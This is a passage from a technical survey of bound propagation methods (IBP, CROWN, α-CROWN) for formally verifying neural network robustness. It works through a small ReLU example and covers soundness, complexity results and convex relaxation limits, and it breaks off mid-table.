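# Bound propagation for neural networks: certification, robust training and formal explanations

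## What a neural network verifier is asked, and what it can answer

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a neural network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. It starts with limits on the inputs and uses them to compute limits for each layer in turn. Researchers use it mainly in neural network verification, the part of formal methods that tries to prove statements about trained networks, such as that no slight change to a given photograph changes the label the network gives it. The limits take little computation but are often loose, so a verifier (a program that checks such statements) can use them to prove many properties but may not resolve every case.

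### Networks, scores and margins

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, called features, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common choice in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For a whole layer k, with a matrix of weights W and a vector of constants b, this reads:

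hₖ = ReLU(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score, or logit, per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. All the nonlinearity comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs 0). In any region where no unit switches state, the network is a linear function.

Verification mostly works with a single number derived from the scores. Let c be the class that the network predicts at some example x. The margin at an input x′ is

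margin(x′) = score of c at x′ − highest score of any other class at x′

and the prediction holds while the margin is positive.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, three hidden units and two classes, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 + 1)
- score of A = 3.5 − h1 − h2 − h3
- score of B = 0

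The example to verify is x1 = x2 = x3 = 0. At this input, h1 and h2 are 0 and h3 is 1, so A scores 2.5, B scores 0, and the network predicts A with a margin of 2.5. Each feature may vary within [−1, 1].

### The robustness query

Choose an example x, a radius ε, and a set F of features that may vary. The box around x contains every input x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for the features in F and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all the others. The robustness query is whether

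margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the box.

In most of the literature, F contains every feature. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give an equivalent form of the query, which is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the box and check its sign. Any provable lower bound on that margin is enough to prove robustness if it is positive, so computing the exact minimum is unnecessary.

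A proof of this kind shows that the prediction is stable around x, but not that it is correct. If the network mislabels x, the proof shows only that every nearby input gets the same wrong label.

For the running example, ε is 1, and the answer depends on which features may vary:

- If only x3 varies, h3 is at most 2 and the margin never falls below 1.5. The prediction is robust.
- If x1 and x2 vary and x3 stays at 0, the prediction is robust too, though this takes a little more work to see. The sum h1 + h2 always equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these can exceed 2. So the margin is at least 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5.
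- If all three vary, the input (1, 0, 1) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and h3 = 2. The margin is −0.5 and the network predicts B.

### Three possible answers

A verifier can prove the property, disprove it with a counterexample, or return "unknown" (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*). A counterexample is a concrete input inside the box that changes the prediction, such as (1, 0, 1) above. Many tools phrase the question as a search for a counterexample, so in their output "SAT" means that one exists and "UNSAT" means that the property is proved. *FAME* (2026), a work on formal explanations, uses this convention.

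A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, answers every query with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may answer "unknown" even when the property is true. On the second query above, with x1 and x2 free, a complete verifier must eventually return a proof, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" without being in error.

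Bound propagation is incomplete because it replaces each layer's true set of values with a larger and simpler set. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states, the verifier proves the property if the larger set satisfies it and otherwise returns unknown. Used alone, bound propagation never produces a counterexample. A low limit on the margin might reflect a real failure or just a loose limit, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. Practical tools therefore pair bound propagation with a separate search for counterexamples.

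### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Testing, the obvious alternative to verification, can check only finitely many of the infinitely many points in the box. An adversarial attack is a more effective test because it directs the search toward failures. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. Finding a counterexample settles the question, but if PGD finds none, one may still exist where the gradient did not lead.

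This happens in the running example if PGD starts at (0, 0, 0) with all three features free. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are then 0, where common software takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0, so the gradient with respect to x1 and x2 is 0 and PGD doesn't move them. The attack raises x3 to 1, reaches a margin of 1.5 and stops, although (1, 0, 1) is a counterexample. Random starting points help here because only the quarter of starts with x1 ≤ −|x2| get stuck, so ten restarts would almost certainly succeed.

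Random restarts can also fail on real networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight that a small convolutional network seems to classify robustly at ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no input within that ε that changed the label, but exhaustive search found one that the network classifies as a two.

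### Soundness on paper and in code

A verifier's proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, and even a sound algorithm can have a buggy implementation. The field's annual competition therefore penalizes incorrect results heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout 0, and an incorrect result −150. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result in the regular track that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. Agate, an early work in progress, had 955 such results, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one.

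False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network once. Singh and colleagues describe a verifier as also issuing a checkable certificate with each proof, but the competition does not yet require one, and Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. For now, a counterexample from another tool is the main way to discover a false proof. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

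In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount that episode and, as a remedy, provide networks with known counterexamples that attacks do not find. They trained each network both to misclassify certain chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else, then discarded any chosen point that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports a proof on one of those instances has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also adds to the evidence that strong attacks can miss counterexamples that exist.

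Rounding adds a subtler problem, because most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can appear or vanish depending on how the computation is done. The 2026 rules require all counterexamples to be run in one reference program, which makes the verdict reproducible, though it still depends on the machine. Rounding could change the verdict when the margin is a millionth in a large network, but not when it is a positive 0.5 in a network as small as the running example.

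### Why exact answers are expensive

Complete verifiers never have to answer "unknown", but they can take too long. Once every ReLU unit has a fixed state, the network is linear and linear programming settles the query quickly, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The running example has three units and eight combinations, or four because x3 + 1 is never negative in the box. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Its algorithm is sound and complete, and in practice it avoids splitting the problem into most of these combinations. The paper also showed that deciding whether any input meets given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

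The hardness argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of setting k true/false variables so that n clauses such as "a or b or not c" all hold. Let each variable be an input in [0, 1]. For the example clause, the network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))), which never exceeds 1. When the inputs are 0 or 1, y is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Fractional inputs can make every y equal 1 even when no assignment satisfies every clause, so the network also computes ReLU(v − ½) + ReLU(½ − v) for every input v, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. This term replaces the one in the *Reluplex* appendix, which, as printed, also accepts v = ½. The sum of the y values and these terms can reach n + k/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A program that could always decide quickly whether the sum stays below that value would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

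*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later proved hardness for networks with just one layer. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), bounded how many digits a solution needs, a step missing from the argument that solutions are easy to check. Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists, and this problem is coNP-hard. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed that it stays coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the running example. Their result holds for any input region that contains an open set, so choosing a smaller or simpler box does not remove the worst case.

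Even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time bound propagation method can guarantee bounds within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

Bounds can be much faster to compute than exact answers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons. Their own bounds took about a minute on one CPU core for a network with over 10,000. Reluplex finds the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, while the bounds only guarantee a distance within which there is none. That guarantee is often enough for a proof.

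### Where the bounds came from

Bound propagation builds on interval arithmetic, which predates modern neural networks, and on abstract interpretation, the theory of analysing programs through simplified supersets of their states. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. Around 2018, researchers in formal methods and in machine learning both applied such ideas to neural networks. The formal methods researchers treated the network as a program without loops and tracked boxes or zonotopes (boxes after a linear map) through it, which led to DeepZ and then DeepPoly. In machine learning, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter relaxed the exact problem to a linear program, and Fast-Lin and CROWN followed with linear bounds that need no solver. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind returned to plain intervals and called the method interval bound propagation (IBP). The methods from the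 two fields are so similar that Singh and colleagues list them in pairs, DeepZ with Fast-Lin and DeepPoly with CROWN. *Verified SHAP* (2026) separates the two surviving styles by direction, with IBP carrying intervals from the inputs to the outputs and linear methods carrying a pair of linear functions from the outputs back to the inputs.

### Three uses

The most direct use of the bounds is to certify a trained network. This means running the query on many test inputs with every feature free, and counting the inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 still rely mainly on linear bounds for this, and split a query into smaller cases when the first attempt returns unknown. The bounds can also be used in training. They are differentiable functions of the weights, so training on a loss computed from them makes the network easier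 to verify. The third use is explanation. A robustness proof with only some features free guarantees that the classification stays the same for all allowed values of those features, whereas popular explanation methods rank features by influence and guarantee nothing about other inputs. In the running example, a proof with x1 and x2 free means that x3 = 0 alone guarantees class A, whatever values x1 and x2 take within their limits.

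## Computing bounds with intervals and with linear functions

With x1 and x2 free and x3 held at 0, the running example's margin never falls below 0.5. The proof by hand relied on an observation about h1 + h2 that would not carry over to a network with thousands of units. IBP and CROWN use a fixed sequence of matrix operations that works on any feed-forward network. IBP propagates intervals forwards through the network, while CROWN propagates linear functions backwards. CROWN takes more computation but usually gives tighter bounds.

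### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts from the box. Each free feature has the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and each fixed feature has an interval of width zero. To pass intervals through an affine layer z = Wh + b, IBP writes each interval [l, u] as a centre and a radius:

μ = (u + l)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

The layer turns these into a new centre and a new radius:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

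Here |W| holds the absolute values of the weights, and the new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The new radius doesn't depend on the signs of the weights because each input can move by its full radius in either direction. Gowal and colleagues use this form because it takes two matrix multiplications per layer, while computing with the lower and upper limits directly takes four.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both ends also works for any other increasing activation, such as the sigmoid or tanh.

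In the running example, x1 and x2 have centre 0 and radius 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0 and radius 2. The input to the third unit is exactly 1. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2] and h3 is 1. The margin is 3.5 − h1 − h2 − h3, so its IBP bounds are 3.5 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 and 3.5 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 2.5. The lower bound is negative, so a verifier that relies on it returns "unknown".

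Each hidden interval is exact. The bound becomes loose in the last sum, where IBP allows h1 and h2 to equal 2 at the same time. This is impossible because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1, while h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Separate intervals don't capture that both units depend on x2.

IBP can lose more precision in the last layer if it bounds each score separately and then subtracts. Suppose class A's score is h1 and class B's is h1 − 1. The margin is 1 at every input, but if h1 is in [0, 2], the separate intervals include a score of 0 for A and 1 for B, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights. The weight of h1 in the margin is then 1 − 1 = 0, and IBP returns exactly 1. With more than two classes, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over each other class and takes the smallest.

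### Two lines around each ReLU

CROWN keeps track of shared features by expressing the margin as a linear function of earlier layers. Affine layers are linear already, so only the ReLUs need an approximation. If a unit's input z has limits l and u with l ≥ 0, the unit simply outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses its bent graph between two lines:

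αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the graph. ReLU is convex, so it stays below that line between those points. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues set the lower line's slope α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. The earlier method Fast-Lin gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the new rule raised the average certified radius by 26% and the average time per image from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds. However, the rule is applied to each unit separately, and the smallest area for a unit may not give the tightest limit on the margin.

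Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). It uses the same kind of lines. For each neuron, it stores four items: a lower and an upper numerical bound, and a lower and an upper linear function of earlier neurons (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025). *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the DeepPoly and CROWN analyses as equivalent.

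### Substituting backwards

To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN starts at the output, where the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, a·h + c. It then repeats two steps until only input features remain.

1. Replace each hⱼ by a line in its input zⱼ. If the coefficient aⱼ is positive, use the lower line. If it is negative, use the upper line, because a larger hⱼ then makes the margin smaller.
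2. Replace each zⱼ by the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the coefficients of the neurons in the layer before. This step is exact.

For an upper bound on the margin, the choice of lines in step 1 is reversed. This choice depends on the coefficient accumulated so far, not the original weight, so the same neuron may contribute its upper line to one calculation and its lower line to another.

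The result is a linear function a·x′ + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the box. Its smallest value over the box has a closed form:

a·x + c − ε Σ |aᵢ|, summed over the free features

Each free feature moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the function, and the fixed features keep their values. If the region is a ball in another norm, the dual norm of the free features' coefficients replaces the sum of their absolute values. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* calls this final step concretization.

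In the running example, the first two units have l = −2 and u = 2, so their upper lines are ½z + 1. Both h1 and h2 have coefficient −1 in the margin, which calls for the upper lines:

margin ≥ 3.5 − [½(x1 + x2) + 1] − [½(x1 − x2) + 1] − 1 = 0.5 − x1

The x2 terms cancel. Over the box x1 is at most 1, so CROWN's lower limit is −0.5. This is better than IBP's −1.5 but still below zero, although the true minimum is 0.5. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, each unit outputs 1 while its upper line is at 1.5, and the two gaps of 0.5 add up to the difference of 1 between CROWN's limit and the true minimum.

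Raising the constant in A's score from 3.5 to 4.5 adds 1 to the true minimum and to both lower bounds. The true minimum becomes 1.5, CROWN's bound 0.5 and IBP's bound −0.5, so only CROWN proves robustness.

If only x3 varies, both methods return the exact minimum of 1.5 (with the constant back at 3.5), because the third unit's input lies in [0, 2], so the unit is always active and needs no approximation. If all three features vary, CROWN gives a lower bound of −1.5 and IBP gives −2.5, while the true minimum is −0.5. The property is false in this case, so no valid lower bound could be positive.

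A mistake in the sign rule makes the verifier unsound. Using the lower lines with α = 0 in the calculation above would give a "lower limit" of 2.5, but the margin at (1, 0, 0) is 0.5. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) has the rule reversed, so this step is worth checking when implementing the method from lecture slides.

The same slides compare CROWN's backward pass with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. If the box shrinks to a single point, every ReLU with a nonzero input is stable with slope 1 or 0, so CROWN's coefficients are the gradient of the margin. For a larger box, they act as a kind of gradient that remains valid over the whole region, with a constant that accounts for the nonlinearity.

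### Where the intermediate limits come from

The lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, so CROWN needs limits on the input of every hidden unit before it can bound the output. IBP gives exact limits for the first hidden layer, because the input to each unit there is a weighted sum of features that vary independently. For later layers, CROWN treats each unit as the output and runs the backward substitution from there. It works through the layers in order, since each layer's limits depend on the lines in the layers before it.

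Most of the computation goes into these intermediate passes. DeepPoly's back-substitution has to start from every layer, whereas backpropagation normally starts from a single number, the loss. Intermediate convolutional layers typically have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last layer, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020).

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed CROWN-IBP, which skips the intermediate passes by taking all the intermediate bounds from IBP. It then runs one backward pass from the output. For a network with L layers of n neurons each and K classes, an ordinary forward pass takes on the order of Ln² operations. CROWN takes about Ln times as many operations as a forward pass, and CROWN-IBP takes about K times as many. With seven layers of 1,024 neurons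 and ten classes, these factors are roughly 7,000 and 10.

Running times differ less than operation counts because a GPU does many of the operations in parallel. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports times for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data with a seven-layer convolutional network. Ordinary training took 11.9 seconds, training with IBP took 22.2 seconds, and training with IBP followed by a backward pass took 56.1 seconds. Memory can be more limiting than time. In the same experiment, the backward pass without further memory-saving measures ran out of GPU memory on two of the four architectures.

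CROWN-IBP can lose precision relative to CROWN only in deeper networks. In the running example, every hidden unit is in the first layer, so the two methods do the same calculation. Suppose instead that a second hidden layer contained the unit ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3), with x1 and x2 free as before. The sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so this unit always outputs 0.

- IBP puts the unit's input in [−3, 1] and its output in [0, 1].
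- CROWN bounds the input from above by (x1 + 2) − 3 = x1 − 1, which is never positive. It recognizes the unit as inactive and returns exactly 0.
- CROWN-IBP keeps the interval [−3, 1], treats the unit as unstable and draws the upper line ¼(z + 3). Substituting backwards gives an upper limit of ¼(x1 + 2), which is at most 0.75.

Loose intermediate bounds widen the gap between the two lines around an unstable unit and make some stable units look unstable. Both errors carry into later layers.

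LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, avoids unnecessary backward passes by first running IBP to find units that are already stable. The linear form is exact for those units, so Luna keeps their intervals and runs a backward pass only for the unstable ones. It also skips the pass for the first affine layer, where IBP is exact.

### Tuning the slopes by gradient

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by projected gradient descent, as in the PGD attack, but over slopes instead of inputs. The method, which later work calls α-CROWN, starts from the slopes that CROWN's area rule picks, uses automatic differentiation to find how the bound changes with each slope, and keeps every slope within [0, 1]. Because the bound is valid at every step, the verifier can stop as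 soon as it is tight enough, even if the search has not found the best slopes.

Write L(x, α) for the linear function below the margin and U(x, α) for the one above it. The two searches are

- lower limit: maximize over α the minimum over x of L(x, α)
- upper limit: minimize over α the maximum over x of U(x, α)

LeCates and Wu give the objectives in this form. The corresponding formula in *Fast and Complete* has the outer operations the wrong way round, so it would give the loosest bounds.

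The upper limit on the running example's margin shows the effect. Both h1 and h2 have negative coefficients, so the upper limit uses their lower lines. With the same slope α for both units,

margin ≤ 3.5 − α(x1 + x2) − α(x1 − x2) − 1 = 2.5 − 2αx1

This is largest at x1 = −1, where it equals 2.5 + 2α. Both units have u = |l|, so the area rule gives α = 1 and CROWN returns 4.5. IBP's upper limit is 2.5, so CROWN does worse here despite needing more computation. The derivative of 2.5 + 2α is 2, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 lowers α from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0. The upper limit falls to 2.5, which is exact because the margin is 2.5 when x1 and x2 are 0.

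The lower limit stays at −0.5 whatever the slopes, because its calculation uses only the upper lines, which do not contain α. The results for the example, with x1 and x2 free and the constant at 3.5, are as follows.

| Method | Lower limit on the margin | Upper limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| CROWN, α = 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| True range | 0.5 | 2.5 |

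Tuning the slopes can improve lower bounds wherever an unstable unit has a positive coefficient, which is common in larger networks. The best slopes for lower and upper bounds usually differ, so Luna searches for them separately.

Before α-CROWN, verifiers usually obtained tighter bounds by solving a linear program, which minimizes the margin subject to all the lines at once. If the intermediate limits stay fixed, the best possible α gives the same answer as the linear program. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it can also adjust those limits. It computes them with backward passes that have their own slopes, and it optimizes those slopes too, using the gradient of the final bound. A linear program cannot do this, because making the limits variables would make the problem nonlinear.

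In an example that Xu, Zhang and colleagues plot, a linear program gives much tighter bounds than CROWN with untuned slopes, but tuning the slopes quickly makes CROWN's bounds tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program that uses the tuned intermediate limits is slightly tighter still. They estimate that tuning takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program. According to Zhang's slides, bound propagation took roughly seconds in 2021, and a linear program took minutes.

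The search optimizes the final bound, so a step that improves it may loosen some intermediate limits, and later steps then start from worse limits. To prevent this, Luna stores the tightest limit found for each neuron and never uses a looser one. When it replaces a looser limit, it still computes the gradient as if it had not, because otherwise the slopes that produced the looser limit would receive no gradient and could not be corrected.

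### Other activations and other architectures

CROWN needs only a line below and a line above each activation function over [l, u]. The sigmoid, tanh and arctan all curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so Zhang, Weng and colleagues treat them the same way. If the interval is entirely positive, the straight line between the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If the interval is entirely negative, the tangent lies below and the line between the end points lies above. If the interval contains 0, the upper line starts at the left end point and is tangent to the curve at a positive input found by binary search. If that input is greater than u, the line between the end points is used instead. The lower line is constructed in the mirror image, starting from the right end point. In their tests, these activations took only about 20% more time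 than ReLU.

Many networks have a more complex structure than a chain of layers. A residual network adds the output of one layer to that of a later one, and a Transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Early extensions of CROWN to such architectures each needed their own derivation and code. Xu, Shi and colleagues introduced the Python library auto_LiRPA, which works on any computation graph made of supported operations. Each operation has a rule for passing linear bounds back to its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, the library adds up the coefficients from all of them before going further back. Xu, Shi and colleagues proved that the result is a valid bound.

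The library also offers a forward mode, which carries linear functions of the input from layer to layer, much as IBP carries intervals. It can supply intermediate bounds for a final backward pass, and its compute requirements and tightness differ from IBP's.

The region of allowed inputs can also change, because the method uses it only to turn the linear function into a number. When up to six words in a sentence may be replaced with synonyms, Xu, Shi and colleagues compute that number with a short dynamic program instead of the closed form. The program goes through the sentence word by word and records the lowest value reachable with each number of replacements.

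auto_LiRPA supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the leading complete verifiers. Luna covers fewer operations. For sigmoid it offers CROWN but not tuned slopes, for example. It is written in C++, so verifiers in that language can call it without starting Python. LeCates and Wu compared the two tools on the 11 of 16 benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition that Luna supports, giving each 20 tuning steps. On a GPU both finished every instance, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast, depending on the benchmark. Its bounds were narrower on six sets, equal on four and very slightly wider on one. The largest difference in average width was about 10%.

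On CPUs, with a 300-second limit, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Part of the speed difference is probably start-up time. On very small sentence classifiers, Luna averaged 0.5 seconds on a CPU and auto_LiRPA averaged 5.1 seconds. Start-up time matters more when a verifier launches the tool many times than when it keeps the tool running.

Rounding affects the bounds of both tools. A related problem is that converting a network between file formats can make the network that runs differ from the one a verifier analyses. *TORCHLEAN*, by George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), addresses this by defining the network once in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run the network and to compute IBP and CROWN bounds. It can also check bounds from outside tools. Its Lean proofs do not cover the GPU code that speeds up execution.

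### Choosing a method

IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, and CROWN needs intervals for the first layer anyway, so running IBP first adds little computation. Whether IBP alone is enough depends largely on how the network was trained. Xu, Shi and colleagues tested a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, trained without regard to robustness, and let one word change to a synonym. IBP certified 0.6% of the test sentences. Forward linear bounds certified 60.6%, and adding a backward pass raised this to 65.0%. After training on the bounds themselves, IBP certified 76.9% and IBP with a backward pass certified 77.3%.

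For networks trained with IBP, IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with IBP on handwritten digits and then certified it at ε = 0.3 with both methods. Certified accuracy was 89.3% with IBP and 34.7% with CROWN, though the two were much closer at smaller radii. Both methods give valid bounds, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one for each neuron and for the margin. In the running example this gives −0.5 and 2.5, the same as α-CROWN, without any tuning.

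If IBP fails on a network that was not trained for it, CROWN is the natural next method to try for a single query, provided that the intermediate passes fit in memory. CROWN-IBP is better suited to very wide networks with few classes, and to training, which has to recompute the bounds at every step. Tuning the slopes repeats the whole CROWN calculation many times, so it is mainly worthwhile when CROWN's lower limit is only slightly below zero. It also helps to check first whether the slopes affect that limit. In the running example they do not, so α-CROWN cannot prove the second query, however long it runs.

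## Why the bounds can fail to prove a true property

With x1 and x2 free, α-CROWN cannot prove a lower bound above −0.5 on the margin in the running example, although the margin never falls below 0.5. The relaxation causes this gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a relaxation may add values that no input can produce, but must never exclude a value that some input does produce. The verifier is sound because the relaxation keeps every reachable value, and its bounds are tighter when the relaxation adds fewer unreachable ones. IBP and CROWN add unreachable values for different reasons.

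### What IBP loses and what CROWN loses

The first two units receive the inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. As x1 and x2 vary over [−1, 1], the pair (z1, z2) fills the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. IBP keeps only the range [−2, 2] for each value, which allows a square with twice the diamond's area. IBP's bound of −1.5 comes from the square's corner (2, 2), which no input reaches.

This error would occur even without the ReLUs. If the two units simply passed on z1 and z2, the margin would be 2.5 − z1 − z2 = 2.5 − 2·x1, which lies between 0.5 and 4.5. IBP would return −1.5 and 6.5. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, trace the difference to the order of two operations. For two linear layers W1 and W2, and inputs that each vary by ε, the output radii are

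- exact: |W2 W1| ε
- IBP: |W2| |W1| ε

Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets opposite effects cancel. In the example, raising x2 by 1 lowers the margin by 1 through z1 and raises it by 1 through z2. The true effect is 0, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 2. Both effects of x1 are negative, so IBP adds no error for x1. For two linear layers, IBP is exact on every box only if, for each pair of input and output, the effects along all paths have the same sign.

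CROWN expresses its bounds in terms of x1 and x2, so it is exact on affine layers and loses precision only at unstable ReLUs. However, its upper lines must hold over each unit's whole interval, and so over the whole square, including the unreachable corner. Lines that only had to hold on the diamond could be lower.

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "geometric loss" for the error from computing bounds over too large a set of ReLU inputs. Functional loss is the further error from bounding the ReLUs more loosely than that set requires. They note that α-CROWN has no functional loss at a layer, because its best lines match the exact minimum over the box of intervals. The remaining geometric loss can be large. For example, if the inputs to n units fill a ball, the corners of the box around it are √n times as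 far from the centre as the ball's surface.

### The triangle relaxation and the single-neuron barrier

For an unstable ReLU with input limits l and u, the triangle relaxation allows every pair (z, h) with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over [l, u], the smallest convex set that contains that graph. No convex relaxation based only on one ReLU and its input interval can be tighter. CROWN uses the same upper line but only one lower line at a time, while a linear program can use all three inequalities at once.

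In the running example, CROWN obtained a bound of −0.5 on the margin using only the upper lines. Adding the triangle's other two inequalities does not improve this bound, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies all three and gives a margin of exactly −0.5. Tuning the slopes therefore cannot help. Tightening the intermediate limits cannot help either, because −2 and 2 are already exact.

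*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit is general. It described IBP, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other methods in one framework, in which the triangle is the tightest possible convex relaxation of a ReLU. Some earlier methods worked on the dual problem, searching for multipliers that certify a lower limit rather than for the worst input. Salman and colleagues proved that even the dual of the unrelaxed problem gives no better bound than the triangle. Later work calls this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

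To see whether the barrier matters in practice, they spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds the triangle relaxation allows. They solved one linear program for each limit of every hidden neuron, then another for the margin. α-CROWN can beat a linear program that starts from loose intermediate limits, but not this one, which uses the tightest limits the triangle relaxation can give at every layer.

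They compared the results with an exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents each ReLU's state with a variable that is 0 or 1. The solver had a time limit of one hour per input. The table gives shares of the test inputs for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits.

| Training | ε | Misclassified, or counterexample found by the exact solver | Not proved by the exact solver | Not proved with the triangle |
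|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| On propagated bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

At ε = 0.02, at least 12.9% of the test inputs were proved robust by the exact solver but not by the triangle relaxation. The gap is much smaller for the network in the last row, whose training made it easier to verify. So how much the barrier limits the verifier depends on the network.

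### Which functions each relaxation can bound exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, so a verifier might fail on one and succeed on another. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked for which functions at least one ReLU network has exact bounds on every input box. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. For functions of one variable, the answers are:

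| Class of functions | IBP | DeepPoly | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | all | all | all | all |
| Convex | not all | all | all | all |
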